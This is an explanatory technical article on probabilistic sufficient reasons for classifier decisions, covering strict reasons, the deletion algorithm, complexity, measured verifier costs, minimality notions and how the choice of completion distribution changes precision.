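# Probabilistic sufficient reasons: explaining a classifier's decision with a tolerated failure rate

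## Strict sufficient reasons and why they are large and costly

A probabilistic sufficient reason explains a single decision of a machine-learning classifier. It is a set of input features that, when fixed at their values in that case, keep the decision the same for most settings of the remaining features. Researchers developed it by loosening the strict sufficient reason, an older notion from logic that requires the decision to stay the same for every setting. Strict sufficient reasons are appealing because a computer can prove them correct. For neural networks, however, they often contain hundreds of features, and the proofs can take hours for one input.

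A classifier is a function f that maps n features to one of finitely many classes. A feature is one entry of the input, such as an applicant's age or a pixel's brightness, and its domain is the set of values it can take. *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) gives the example of a network that approves a loan for a 30-year-old with an income of 5,000, a job and a good loan history. If the network approves everyone with a job and a good loan history, whatever their age and income, then those two features explain the approval.

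Let x be the input being explained and S a set of features. A completion of S is any input that agrees with x on the features in S, while the other features can take any values in their domains. S is a strict sufficient reason for the decision f(x) if f(z) = f(x) for every completion z of S. Much of the literature calls this an abductive explanation, and logicians call a strict sufficient reason with no superfluous feature a prime implicant.

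The function f(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3), where each feature is 0 or 1, gives the decision 1 at the input (1,1,1). Of the eight possible inputs, only (0,0,1), (0,1,1) and (1,0,1) get a 0. The set {1,2} is a strict reason because both of its completions, (1,1,0) and (1,1,1), get a 1. The set {1,3} fails because one of its completions is (1,0,1). The only other strict reason is the full set {1,2,3}, whose only completion is the explained input itself.

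### The deletion algorithm

The full set of features is always a strict reason, so the task is to find a smaller one. A minimum strict reason has the fewest features of all strict reasons for the decision. A strict reason is subset-minimal if none of its proper subsets is also a strict reason. A subset-minimal reason is not always minimum. For the function x1 OR (x2 AND x3) at (1,1,1), both {1} and {2,3} are subset-minimal, but only {1} is minimum.

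The standard method for finding a subset-minimal reason is the deletion algorithm, which Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva brought to neural networks in 2019. It relies on a verifier, a program that either proves no completion changes the decision or finds one that does.

1. Start with all n features fixed at their values in x.
2. Pick a feature and free it, leaving the others as they are.
3. Run the verifier on the remaining fixed set. If some completion changes the decision, put the feature back for good. If none does, leave it free for good.
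4. Repeat with the next feature until each has had one turn.

On the running example, the algorithm tries the features in the order 1, 2, 3. When it frees feature 1, the verifier finds (0,1,1), which is classified as 0, so the algorithm fixes feature 1 again. When it frees feature 2, the verifier finds the counterexample (1,0,1), so the algorithm fixes feature 2 again as well. When it frees feature 3, with features 1 and 2 fixed, no completion changes the decision, so feature 3 stays free and the algorithm returns {1,2}.

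One pass is enough to find a strict reason with no smaller one inside it, because the strict test is monotone. If S is a strict reason and T contains S, then T is also a strict reason, since every completion of T is a completion of S and gets the same decision. Suppose the algorithm returned a set S that contained a smaller strict reason S′, and let i be a feature in S but not in S′. When the algorithm tested i, the features still fixed included all of S except i, and therefore all of S′. By monotonicity, those fixed features formed a strict reason, so the verifier would have found no counterexample and the algorithm would have freed i, which contradicts i being in S. Monotonicity also means that if no single feature can be removed from a strict reason, no larger group of features can be removed either.

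The order in which deletion tries to remove features determines which subset-minimal set it finds. On x1 OR (x2 AND x3), trying feature 1 first leads to {2,3}, while trying feature 3 first leads to {1}. *FAME* (2026), which presents a method that needs no such order, treats this dependence as a basic weakness of deletion, along with the need to run the steps one after another. The effect of order on real networks can be large. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma and Urban (2025) explained the same small traffic-sign classifier with several orderings. Explanations averaged 737 pixels with one ordering and 352 with another.

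### Why the sets grow

A strict reason must hold for every completion, and the number of completions is exponential in the number of free features. With 500 free binary features, there are 2^500 completions. A feature cannot be removed from the reason if even one completion would then get a different decision, however unusual that input is.

*Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, a survey by Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, illustrates this with a toy network. It has three inputs, each ranging from 0 to 4, and two hidden neurons with values max(0, 2·x1 + x3) and max(0, −x1 + x2 − x3). The network returns class 1 when the first hidden value is at least four times the second, and class 2 otherwise. At the input (1,1,3) it returns class 1, and {1,3} is a subset-minimal strict reason, as are {1,2} and {2,3}. Feature 3 alone is not enough because, with x3 fixed at 3, the network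 returns class 2 exactly when x2 exceeds 3.75 + 1.5·x1. This happens in one corner of the allowed range, covering 1/768 of the area of all possible pairs (x1, x2), and {1,3} includes feature 1 only to exclude that corner.

The mismatch gets worse with more features. Suppose a classifier on 20 binary features returns 1 everywhere except on the 20 inputs that differ from the explained input in exactly one feature. Fewer than 2 in 100,000 inputs get a 0, but leaving any feature out of the set allows the completion that flips only that feature, so the only strict reason contains all 20. This example is artificial, but small, carefully chosen changes to an input are known to flip the decisions of neural networks, and completions of this kind are what rule out smaller sets here.

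### What the search costs

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by how the work grows with the size of the input, and four of its classes matter here.

- P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input.
- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
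- coNP contains the problems in which every "no" has such a certificate.
- Σ2p contains the problems of the form "is there a choice such that, for every reply, a condition holds?", where the condition itself is checkable in polynomial time.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it efficiently, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard or coNP-hard problem, and most researchers expect that none exists.

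Checking whether a given set of features is a strict reason is in coNP, because a single completion with a different decision proves that it is not. For neural networks, the problem is coNP-complete. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the complementary problem, deciding whether a counterexample exists, is NP-complete. The work on faster explanations in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) starts from this result. The deletion algorithm runs one such check per feature, so a 28-by-28 image requires 784 checks.

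A verifier can avoid some searches by first pushing intervals through the network, which takes little compute. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. With the first input fixed at 0.7 and the second free between 0.2 and 0.5, interval arithmetic puts the winning output between 1.1 and 1.7 and the other between 0.4 and 1.0. These ranges do not overlap, so the second input can be left free without any search. With the second input fixed at 0.2 and the first free between 0 and 0.7, the ranges are 0.2 to 1.0 and −0.3 to 0.5. These overlap, but interval arithmetic overestimates the true ranges, so the overlap doesn't show whether the first input can be left free.

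The verifier then has to split the problem into cases. These networks usually use ReLU neurons, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron whose input could be positive or negative therefore gives two cases, with tighter bounds in each, and k such neurons can give up to 2^k combinations. In practice, good bounds let the verifier settle most cases early, but the worst case is still exponential, so users set a time limit. If time runs out, the algorithm has no proof that the feature can be left free, so it keeps the feature in the reason. The result is still a correct strict reason, but it may no longer be subset-minimal.

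Finding a minimum set is even harder. It means deciding whether some set of at most k features keeps the decision the same under every completion, and this "there exists, for all" form is characteristic of Σ2p. Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that the problem is Σ2p-hard for neural networks and already NP-hard for decision trees (recounted in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026). Checking every set of five pixels in a 784-pixel image by brute force would take about 2.4 trillion runs of the verifier. Nearly all working tools therefore settle for subset-minimal sets, or for sets only partly reduced when time runs out.

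### Measured sizes and times

Most experiments on image classifiers use a weaker test than the definition above. They let each free pixel vary by only a small distance ε from its original value (on a scale from 0 to 1) instead of over its whole domain. This makes verification easier and cannot make the minimum set larger, since any set that guarantees the decision for all completions also guarantees it for the nearby ones.

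De Palma and Urban cover the widest range of network sizes. Their tool, FaVeX, speeds up deletion by testing features in batches where it can and starting each search for a counterexample from the previous search's near miss. They used three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits, 784 pixels), GTSRB (traffic signs, 1,024 pixels) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 1,024 pixels). The table gives per-image averages for ordinary explanations, the kind described so far.

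| Network | Dataset | ε | Pixels in the explanation | Time | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 20 ReLUs | MNIST | 0.1 | 71 | 21 s | 100 |
| Fully connected, 20 ReLUs | GTSRB | 0.05 | 352 | 26 s | 100 |
| Fully connected, 100 ReLUs | MNIST | 0.2 | 83 | 48 s | 100 |
| Fully connected, 100 ReLUs | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 204 | 14 s | 100 |
| Convolutional, about 25,000 ReLUs | MNIST | 0.25 | 248 | 45 min | 10 |
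| Convolutional, about 25,000 ReLUs | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 461 | 2.5 h | 10 |
| Convolutional, about 230,000 ReLUs | MNIST | 0.25 | 452 | 4 h | 3 |
| Convolutional, about 230,000 ReLUs | CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 731 | 7.1 h | 3 |

On the largest network, the explanation covers 58% of the digit image and 71% of the photograph. The last two rows are based on three images each, and ε changes from row to row, so the table does not isolate the effect of network size. More importantly, the verifier never found a counterexample while computing these explanations on the convolutional networks. Every pixel that stayed in the explanation did so because a query hit its 60-second limit. Some of those pixels may well be removable, so the sizes reflect the limits of the verifier as much as the behaviour of the network.

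De Palma and Urban therefore propose a variant in which pixels with an unresolved query remain in the explanation, marked as unknown, but may vary during later queries. The larger search region makes counterexamples easier to find. On the largest network, this cut the time to explain a digit to 74 minutes, and the verifier found counterexamples for 207 of the 457 pixels in the explanation. The explanation's size hardly changed, so the variant's benefits are speed and knowing which pixels matter most. These conditions were favourable, since the convolutional networks had gone through training meant to make them easier to verify.

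Bassan and colleagues reduce computation time in another way, by merging neurons that behave alike into a smaller network. Any strict reason for the smaller network is also one for the original, and they restore neurons only where the smaller network is too coarse to settle a query. On an MNIST classifier with seven hidden layers of 200 neurons and ε = 0.01, this lowered the average time from 208 to 122 seconds. When they stopped both methods after 100 seconds, plain deletion had reduced the reason to 409 pixels and their method had reduced it to 204. On their traffic-sign network, the average time fell from 6.5 hours to 2.8.

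Gomes and colleagues checked completions over the whole domain, as the definition requires, using a solver for mixed-integer linear programs as the verifier. For an MNIST network with six layers of eight neurons, the established method took 9,171 seconds for 20 images, or nearly eight minutes each. Adding the interval step reduced this to about two minutes each, although the extra bookkeeping made the process slower on their smallest MNIST network. Queiroz and colleagues cut the domain into slices and simplified the network within each, which reduced the time by up to 40% on some deeper networks but increased it on small ones. These gains are useful, but the networks are tiny by modern standards.

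According to Bassan's lecture slides *Formal XAI*, the largest networks that verifiers could handle grew from under 100 neurons in 2017 to roughly ten million by 2023 to 2025, which is still short of state-of-the-art models. Computing explanations will probably keep lagging behind checking robustness, because each explanation takes many verifier runs instead of one.

### The case for short explanations

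Faster verifiers would not help if even the smallest strict reason is large, and one argument that large reasons are of little use comes from psychology. In 1956 George Miller estimated that people can hold about seven items, plus or minus two, in immediate memory. Researchers working on formal explanations have borrowed this figure as a rough limit on the size of a reason, because people can do little with a rule of forty conditions if they have to keep it in mind while checking it against a case.

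The argument is strongest for tabular data such as loan applications, where each feature is a separate condition to remember. It is weaker for images, because Miller's items are chunks and a viewer may see a hundred adjacent pixels as one stroke of a digit. But an explanation that covers most of an image still fails, because it hardly singles anything out. De Palma and Urban make this complaint about an explanation of their largest network's decision on one MNIST digit.

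Bassan, Huang and Katz say the main motive for moving to probabilistic reasons is that strict ones are large and rigid. A probabilistic reason only has to preserve the decision with probability at least δ. In the three-input network above, if values are spread evenly over their ranges and the decision is allowed to change in one completion out of a hundred, feature 3 alone would be enough to explain the decision.

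## What a δ-relevant set is, and three meanings of "smallest"

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, gave the relaxed notion the definition that later work builds on. Take a classifier f, an input x and a set S of features. Hold the features in S at their values in x, draw all the others at random, and see whether the decision is still f(x). The probability that it is still f(x) is the precision of S:

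p(S) = Pr[ f(z) = f(x), given that z agrees with x on S ].

The set S is δ-relevant if p(S) ≥ δ.

In the original setting, every feature is 0 or 1, and an independent fair coin flip sets each free feature. All completions are then equally likely, so p(S) is the share of completions that get the same decision as x. This section uses uniform completions, although other distributions can give very different values of p(S).

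When δ = 1, a δ-relevant set is a strict sufficient reason, because with finitely many equally likely completions, a probability of 1 allows no exceptions. The full set of features is always a strict sufficient reason, so a δ-relevant set exists for every δ. When δ = 0, every set of features is δ-relevant.

The size of strict reasons is one argument for this relaxation, and existing practice is another. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, the journal version of the work, point out that many practical explanation tools already randomise the features they rate as unimportant and estimate how much the output changes. These tools were searching for high-precision sets before anyone had defined the problem. A formal definition lets researchers ask how hard that problem is and how well the tools solve it.

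### Names, and two uses of δ

A δ-relevant set has several other names. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, call it a δ-sufficient reason, and *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) notes that the two terms mean the same thing. Bassan and colleagues call it a "local δ-sufficient reason" and allow any distribution over the free features. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, call it a "weak probabilistic abductive explanation", where "weak" means that the set may contain superfluous features. They also allow non-binary features and more than two classes, which doesn't change the formula for p(S).

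The symbol δ is more likely to cause mistakes. Here it always means the required probability, so δ = 0.95 allows a failure rate of 0.05. Some texts instead use δ for the tolerated failure rate, so a smaller δ is stricter. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2021) uses δ both ways, as a lower limit on success in one definition and an upper limit on failure in another.

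### Precision on a small example

The function f(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3) from the previous section also appears in both papers by Wäldchen and colleagues, who show that a small neural network can compute it. It returns 1 at the input (1,1,1). Its three features give only eight sets to check.

| Fixed features | Completions that get a 1 | p(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 of 8 | 5/8 |
| {1} | 3 of 4 | 3/4 |
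| {2} | 3 of 4 | 3/4 |
| {3} | 1 of 4 | 1/4 |
| {1,2} | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| {1,3} | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
| {2,3} | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
| {1,2,3} | 1 of 1 | 1 |

How many features an explanation needs depends on δ. When δ is above 3/4, the explanation needs both features 1 and 2, as in the strict case. When δ is between 5/8 and 3/4, either feature alone is enough. When δ is 5/8 or below, the empty set qualifies, because the function returns 1 on five of its eight inputs. An empty explanation is correct by the definition, but it shows only that the decision is common and gives no information about this particular input. To get an informative explanation, a user has to set δ above the share of all inputs that receive the decision. For a classifier that approves 97% of all possible applications, even δ = 0.95 is too low to explain an approval informatively.

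The table also shows that adding features to a set that passes can make it fail, which never happens in the strict case. Fixing feature 1 gives a precision of 3/4, but fixing feature 3 as well lowers it to 1/2, so {1} is 0.7-relevant and {1,3} is not.

Izza and colleagues attribute this to p(S) being a fraction whose numerator and denominator both change. Fixing another feature removes completions, including some that keep the decision, so the ratio can rise or fall. For binary features, we can see which way it moves by splitting the completions by the value of a free feature i. Half give i its value in x and half give it the opposite value, so the precision with i free is the average of the precisions in the two halves. With feature 1 fixed and feature 3 free, the half with x3 = 1 has precision 1/2 and the half with x3 = 0 has precision 1, which averages to 3/4. Fixing feature 3 at 1 keeps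 only the first half, so the precision falls to 1/2.

So fixing a feature lowers the precision whenever its actual value is less favourable to the decision than the alternative. For example, if a loan applicant is approved despite a missed payment, adding the missed payment to an explanation lowers its precision. Adding a feature to a strict reason cannot lower its precision, because at δ = 1 both halves must already have precision 1.

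Shapley values help clarify the role of feature 3. They come from cooperative game theory and score each feature by its average contribution to the output. Wäldchen and colleagues show that one common version uses the same quantity as the δ-relevant set, the precision p(S). When the decision is 1, this version defines the worth of a set S as p(S) minus the precision of the empty set. In the example, features 1 and 2 each score 7/24 and feature 3 scores −5/24. The scores add up to 3/8, the difference between the precision of the full set and that of the empty set. Feature 3's negative score means that it counts against the decision, which the explanation {1,2} leaves out. But unlike a sufficient reason, the scores do not show that features 1 and 2 together determine the decision.

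### A monotone alternative and its weakness

Izza and colleagues tried to restore monotonicity by changing the definition. They measure how often a random input from the whole space is both a completion of S and a failure, rather than how often completions of S fail. A set passes if this joint probability is at most some tolerance. Fixing more features never adds inputs that count against the set, so every set that contains a passing set also passes, and the deletion algorithm again works in one pass.

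The drawback is that a large set can pass the test just because few inputs match it. With binary features, the joint probability is (1 − p(S)) divided by 2^|S|, where |S| is the number of fixed features. In the running example, {1,3} has a joint failure probability of only 1/8, even though half of its completions fail. With five fixed features, only one input in 32 is a completion, so the joint probability is below 0.05 whichever five features are fixed. A reader who takes such a set as a rule for the inputs that match it may find that the rule fails for most of them. Their later papers return to p(S), even though it is not monotone.

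### How much smaller the sets can be

A majority vote shows how many fewer features a reason can need when some failures are tolerated. Suppose a classifier has 101 binary inputs and returns 1 if at least 51 of them are 1, and the input being explained is all ones. A strict reason needs 51 features, because with only 50 fixed, the other 51 could all be 0 and the decision would change.

A δ-relevant set only has to keep the decision at 1 with probability at least δ. If k votes are fixed at 1, the other 101 − k are coin flips, and the decision stays at 1 if at least 51 − k of them come up 1. The binomial distribution gives this a probability of about 0.947 for k = 15 and 0.959 for k = 16. At δ = 0.95, the smallest δ-relevant set has 16 features, less than a third as many as the strict reason.

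The gap widens as the number of voters grows.

| Inputs | Strict reason | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 51 | 21 | 16 |
| 1,001 | 501 | 71 | 51 |
| 10,001 | 5,001 | 230 | 164 |

The strict reason grows in proportion to the number of inputs n, while the δ-relevant set grows with √n because coin flips largely cancel out. Each fixed vote raises the expected number of ones by half a vote, so k fixed votes put the expected total k/2 above the tie. The n − k free votes vary around their mean with a standard deviation of √(n − k)/2. To keep the decision with probability 0.95, the lead must be about 1.64 standard deviations, so k ≈ 1.64·√(n − k). For n = 101, this gives roughly 15.2, which rounds up to 16. A strict reason must hold even when every free vote goes the other way, which happens in fewer than one completion in 10^25 with 16 of the 101 votes fixed.

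The table also shows that raising δ from 0.95 to 0.99 adds only five features at n = 101. Even δ = 0.999 needs only 27 features, so nearly all the reduction in size comes from allowing a failure rate of a fraction of a percent.

Tolerating some failures does not always allow a much smaller set. Suppose the classifier returns 1 only if all 101 inputs are 1. Freeing a single feature halves the precision, because one of its two values changes the decision, so for any δ above 1/2 the only δ-relevant set is the full set. The relaxation helps when few completions change the decision, as when many features each contribute a little, but not when every feature is essential. The figures for the majority vote also depend on the free votes being independent. If those votes tended to agree, they would cancel out less and the sets would have to be larger.

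### Minimum, subset-minimal and locally minimal

"Smallest" has two meanings for strict reasons but three for δ-relevant sets. The third arises because, without monotonicity, two conditions that are equivalent for strict reasons are no longer equivalent. The table gives the three conditions and Izza and colleagues' names for them.

| Term | Condition on a δ-relevant set S | Other name |
|---|---|---|
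| Minimum | No δ-relevant set has fewer features | MinPAXp |
| Subset-minimal | No proper subset of S is δ-relevant | PAXp |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one feature from S gives a set that is not δ-relevant | LmPAXp |

Arenas and colleagues call the first kind "minimum" and the second "minimal", which is easy to misread.

Every minimum set is subset-minimal, and every subset-minimal set is locally minimal, but neither converse holds. For the function x1 OR (x2 AND x3) from the previous section, {2,3} is subset-minimal but not minimum, because {1} is smaller.

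The difference between subset-minimal and locally minimal shows up in a function that returns 1 unless exactly two of its three inputs are 1. At (1,1,1) it returns 1, and its precision depends only on how many features are fixed:

- With all three features fixed, p(S) = 1.
- With any two fixed, p(S) = 1/2, because setting the free feature to 0 leaves exactly two ones.
- With any one fixed, p(S) = 1/2, because two of the four completions have exactly two ones.
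- With none fixed, p(S) = 5/8, because three of the eight inputs have exactly two ones.

When δ is 5/8 and the deletion algorithm uses a test of precision in place of the verifier, freeing any single feature gives a precision of 1/2, which is too low, so the algorithm returns the full set. That set is locally minimal, but the minimum is the empty set, which also passes. The algorithm cannot reach the empty set by freeing one feature at a time, because every set in between fails.

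Arenas and colleagues make the same point with a decision tree on three features at the input (1,1,1). At δ = 5/8, the full set and the empty set pass, but no two-feature set does. Their tree must compute this same function. Each two-feature set has only two completions, the input and one other, so it fails only if the other gets a 0. This gives three zeros, and the empty set would fail if there were a fourth.

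The problem also occurs at thresholds well above 5/8. The three-input function is a small version of the previous section's 20-feature classifier, which returns 0 only when exactly one feature differs from the explained input. With m features free, m of the 2^m completions get a 0, so the precision is 1 − m/2^m. This is 1/2 for one free feature and for two, 0.84 for five, 0.97 for eight and 0.99998 for all 20. At δ = 0.95, deletion frees one feature, gets a precision of 1/2 and fixes the feature again. It does the same for every other feature and returns all 20, although the empty set meets the threshold. It would have to free at least eight features at once to reach 0.95.

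### What deletion still guarantees

In such cases, the set the algorithm returns has still passed the precision test, so the stated probability holds. It also contains at least one subset-minimal set, because a finite set that passes must have a smallest passing subset. But the user can't be sure that every feature in the returned set is needed.

Even local minimality takes more care than in the strict case, because a feature that the algorithm had to keep early on may become removable later. This happens with the function x3 AND (x1 OR NOT x2) at (1,1,1) when δ = 3/4. One pass in the order 1, 2, 3 goes as follows.

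1. Free feature 1. The set {2,3} has precision 1/2, so feature 1 stays.
2. Free feature 2. The set {1,3} has precision 1, so feature 2 goes.
3. Free feature 3. The set {1} has precision 1/2, so feature 3 stays.

The pass ends with {1,3}, but {3} alone has precision 3/4, which meets the threshold. Feature 1 was needed only while feature 2 was fixed at a value unfavourable to the decision. The deletion procedure that Izza and colleagues give makes a single pass, so it can return a set that is not locally minimal by their own definition. Arenas and colleagues avoid this by starting again from the first feature after every successful removal and stopping only when no single removal works.

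For monotone classifiers, this repeated deletion does reach a subset-minimal set. A classifier with binary features is monotone if changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the decision from 1 to 0. The majority vote is monotone. Arenas and colleagues prove that if a δ-relevant set for such a classifier is not subset-minimal, then at least one feature can be removed on its own and the set stays δ-relevant.

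Suppose the decision is 1 and both S and some proper subset T pass. If S contains a feature with value 0, that feature is unfavourable to the decision, so freeing it cannot lower the precision, and the remaining set still passes. If all the features in S have value 1, fixing more of them never lowers the precision. Removing any one feature that is in S but not in T then leaves a set that contains T, so its precision is at least p(T), which is at least δ, and it passes too. For a decision of 0, the same argument applies with the two values exchanged.

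Monotonicity is a property of the classifier, not of p(S), which can still fall when S grows. The running example becomes monotone if we replace feature 3 with its opposite, but adding that feature to {1} still lowers the precision from 3/4 to 1/2. Monotonicity does rule out the case where no single feature can be removed from a δ-relevant set but several can be removed together.

For other classifiers, checking that a set is subset-minimal means considering all its proper subsets, and a set of 20 features has about a million of them. Even for decision trees, subset-minimal δ-relevant sets are not easy to find unless P equals NP, although subset-minimal strict reasons are. Whether to settle for deletion therefore depends on how often the traps occur.

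### How often the notions coincide on decision trees

A decision tree classifies an input by testing one feature at each node and following the matching branch down to a leaf. Every input follows exactly one path, so we can compute a set's precision exactly by counting the completions on each path. Izza and colleagues give the example of a tree with two four-valued features and one two-valued feature, where the explained input is (4,4,2). The set {1,3} is a strict reason. If only feature 3 is fixed, the decision changes on one of the 16 completions, (1,1,2), so the precision is 15/16, or 0.9375. Feature 3 alone is therefore a δ-relevant set at δ = 0.93. It is also the minimum, since the empty set has a precision of only 21/32.

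The experiment used trees of depth at most 16, trained on seven public datasets, and covered up to 500 randomly chosen inputs from each. Deletion started from the features on the input's path through the tree, which already form a strict reason, and tried first the features whose removal would lower precision least. A constraint solver then checked whether any proper subset of the result was also δ-relevant. In a separate run, the solver looked for a minimum set. All completions were equally likely.

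The sizes in the table are the average number of features per explanation, and the last two columns give the share of deletion results that were subset-minimal.

| Dataset | Nodes in the tree | Minimum, δ = 1 | Minimum, δ = 0.95 | Deletion, δ = 0.95 | Subset-minimal, δ = 0.95 | Subset-minimal, δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 1,241 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 99.0% | 96.4% |
| dermatology | 71 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 99.3% | 100% |
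| kr-vs-kp | 231 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 100% | 99.0% |
| letter | 3,261 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 100% | 100% |
| soybean | 219 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 100% | 98.5% |
| spambase | 141 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 100% | 100% |
| texture | 257 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 100% | 100% |

On average across the seven datasets, 99.8% of the sets that deletion returned were subset-minimal at δ = 0.95, and 99.1% were at δ = 0.90. The returned sets were also nearly as small as possible, averaging at most 0.1 features more than the minimum at δ = 0.95 and at most 0.2 more at δ = 0.90. Deletion took about 0.01 seconds or less per input, while finding a minimum set took 18 seconds on average for the largest tree, so there is little reason to use a more exact method on these trees.

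*Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*, an earlier paper by the same group (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022), found that deletion usually gives subset-minimal sets. Decision diagrams, which resemble trees whose branches can merge again, behave similarly. On six datasets with up to 100 inputs each, Izza and colleagues found that at least 98% of the deletion results were subset-minimal, except on one dataset at δ = 0.90, where the share was 94.6%.

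These conditions suited deletion. The paths had between 5 and 12 features on average, so the algorithm had few chances to remove the wrong one, and the ordering steered it towards removals that lowered the precision little. For a neural network on images, deletion would start from hundreds of pixels, and the precision would usually be estimated instead of counted exactly. The traps may be rare there too, since setting one pixel at random seldom changes the decision, but the results on trees do not establish that.

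The table also shows more modest savings in size than the majority vote does. Lowering δ from 1 to 0.95 halved the size of the explanations on spambase, a dataset of emails labelled as spam or not. On the other six datasets it removed less than one feature on average, and on soybean the average size was unchanged to one decimal place. Strict reasons for these trees were already short, at four to eight features.

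## Which completions count: the choice of distribution

The precisions in the previous section are calculated with all completions equally likely. A strict sufficient reason needs no such assumption, because it holds for every completion, however rare. Whether a set is δ-relevant depends on the distribution chosen for the free features, so a set that keeps the decision the same with probability at least 0.95 under one distribution can fall short under another.

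### Five completion distributions

In the running example, f(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3) and the input is (1,1,1). Suppose that in the data feature 2 always equals feature 1, while feature 3 is an independent coin flip, and that (0,0,0), (0,0,1), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1) each occur a quarter of the time. The table gives the precision of the empty set ∅ and of {1} under five distributions.

| Distribution | How the free features get their values | p(∅) | p({1}) |
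|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Every combination is equally likely | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| Independent | Each feature separately, with its own frequency in the data | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| Row resampling | All together, from a random row of a finite dataset | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Conditional | As they occur among inputs that share the fixed values | 0.75 | 1 |
| Distance-weighted, σ = 2 | Combinations closer to the explained input are more likely | 0.80 | 0.895 |

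With feature 1 fixed, the only completion classified as 0 is (1,0,1). Conditioning on x1 = 1 forces x2 to be 1, so this completion has probability 0 and the precision is 1. The uniform, independent and row-resampling distributions do not preserve the dependence between features 1 and 2, and they give (1,0,1) a probability of 1/4. Half of their draws have x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, a combination that never occurs in the data.

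Row resampling does preserve the links among the free features. When no feature is fixed, it returns only real rows, so p(∅) is the share of real inputs that the classifier labels 1. Independent draws break those links too, so they give 0.625 instead of 0.75.

The uniform and independent rows of the table agree only because each feature equals 1 in half of the dataset's rows. If feature 2 equaled 1 in 90% of the dataset's rows, independent draws would give {1} a precision of 0.95, compared with 0.55 if it equaled 1 in only 10%.

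The distance-weighted distribution comes from Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), who use it to explain decisions with short linear functions. It gives each completion a weight of exp(−σ × the number of changed features), where the user chooses σ. At σ = 2, each change multiplies the weight by about 0.135. Among the completions of {1}, (1,1,1) has weight 1, (1,0,1) and (1,1,0) each have weight 0.135, and (1,0,0) has weight 0.018. The failing completion has 0.135 of the total weight of 1.289, or 10.5%, so the precision is 0.895.

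The same weights result if each free feature independently keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^−σ). At σ = 0 this probability is 1/2, which gives the uniform distribution. At σ = 1, about a quarter of the free features change, and at σ = 1.75 about one in seven. Draws therefore stay near the explained input, but the distribution ignores correlations between features, as the uniform distribution does.

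The majority vote from the previous section shows how much the choice can matter. Its 101 voters each cast a 0 or a 1, and the explained input is all ones. Suppose that in the data the voters always agree, with all ones in half the rows and all zeros in the other half. At δ = 0.95, the minimum set has:

- 16 features under the uniform and independent distributions, as before;
- 51 features under row resampling, because half the time all the free votes are 0, and then only 51 fixed ones can carry the decision;
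- one feature under conditioning, because one vote reveals all the others;
- no features under the distance-weighted distribution with σ = 1, because each vote stays at 1 with probability 0.73 and the ones almost always keep their majority.

The classifier, the input and δ are the same in all four cases. Agreement among the voters makes the minimum set larger if the draws ignore the fixed votes and smaller if the draws depend on them.

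Setting δ = 1 matches the strict test only if the distribution gives every completion a positive probability. In the running example, {1} has a precision of 1 under conditioning, but it is not a strict reason, because (1,0,1), a completion with zero probability, gets a different decision.

### Unrealistic and missing inputs

Distributions that ignore correlations between features can produce nonsensical inputs. If a few pixels of a photograph are fixed and the rest are drawn uniformly at random, the result looks like static around the fixed pixels, so the explanation's precision mostly reflects how the classifier handles static.

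Tabular data can have the same problem. Koriche and colleagues split each numerical attribute into four ranges and represent it by four on/off features, exactly one of which is on for any real person. Their distribution changes these features independently. At σ = 1, a draw leaves exactly one of the four on about 40% of the time. Their heart-disease dataset has five such attributes, so if no feature is fixed, only about 1% of draws describe a possible patient on even those five attributes. The other 99% put at least one attribute in several ranges at once or in none.

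Conditioning avoids such inputs but requires an estimate of the conditional distribution. Bassan and colleagues note that approximating the true distribution accurately is often infeasible and that a fixed dataset is the natural substitute. The precision of S is then the share of rows matching x on S that get the same decision. This share is easy to compute, but few rows match when S contains many features. With 50,000 rows of independent fair coin flips, fixing 16 features leaves fewer than one matching row on average. If the explained input is itself in the dataset, it may be the only match, and S then has a precision of 1 because no other row is counted. If no row matches, the precision is undefined.

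Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) point out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that even a large sample often gives plausible inputs a probability of zero. Researchers therefore usually fit a smooth model of the data, such as a multivariate normal distribution or a neural network, and compute conditional probabilities from it. The stated precision then depends on how well this second model fits the data.

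### Breaking correlations or keeping them

Researchers disagree about whether the distribution of the free features should be conditioned on the values of the fixed ones. Most of the argument has been about Shapley values, but it applies here too, because those scores also come from averaging the classifier's output over completions. If the features are independent, both choices give the same distribution.

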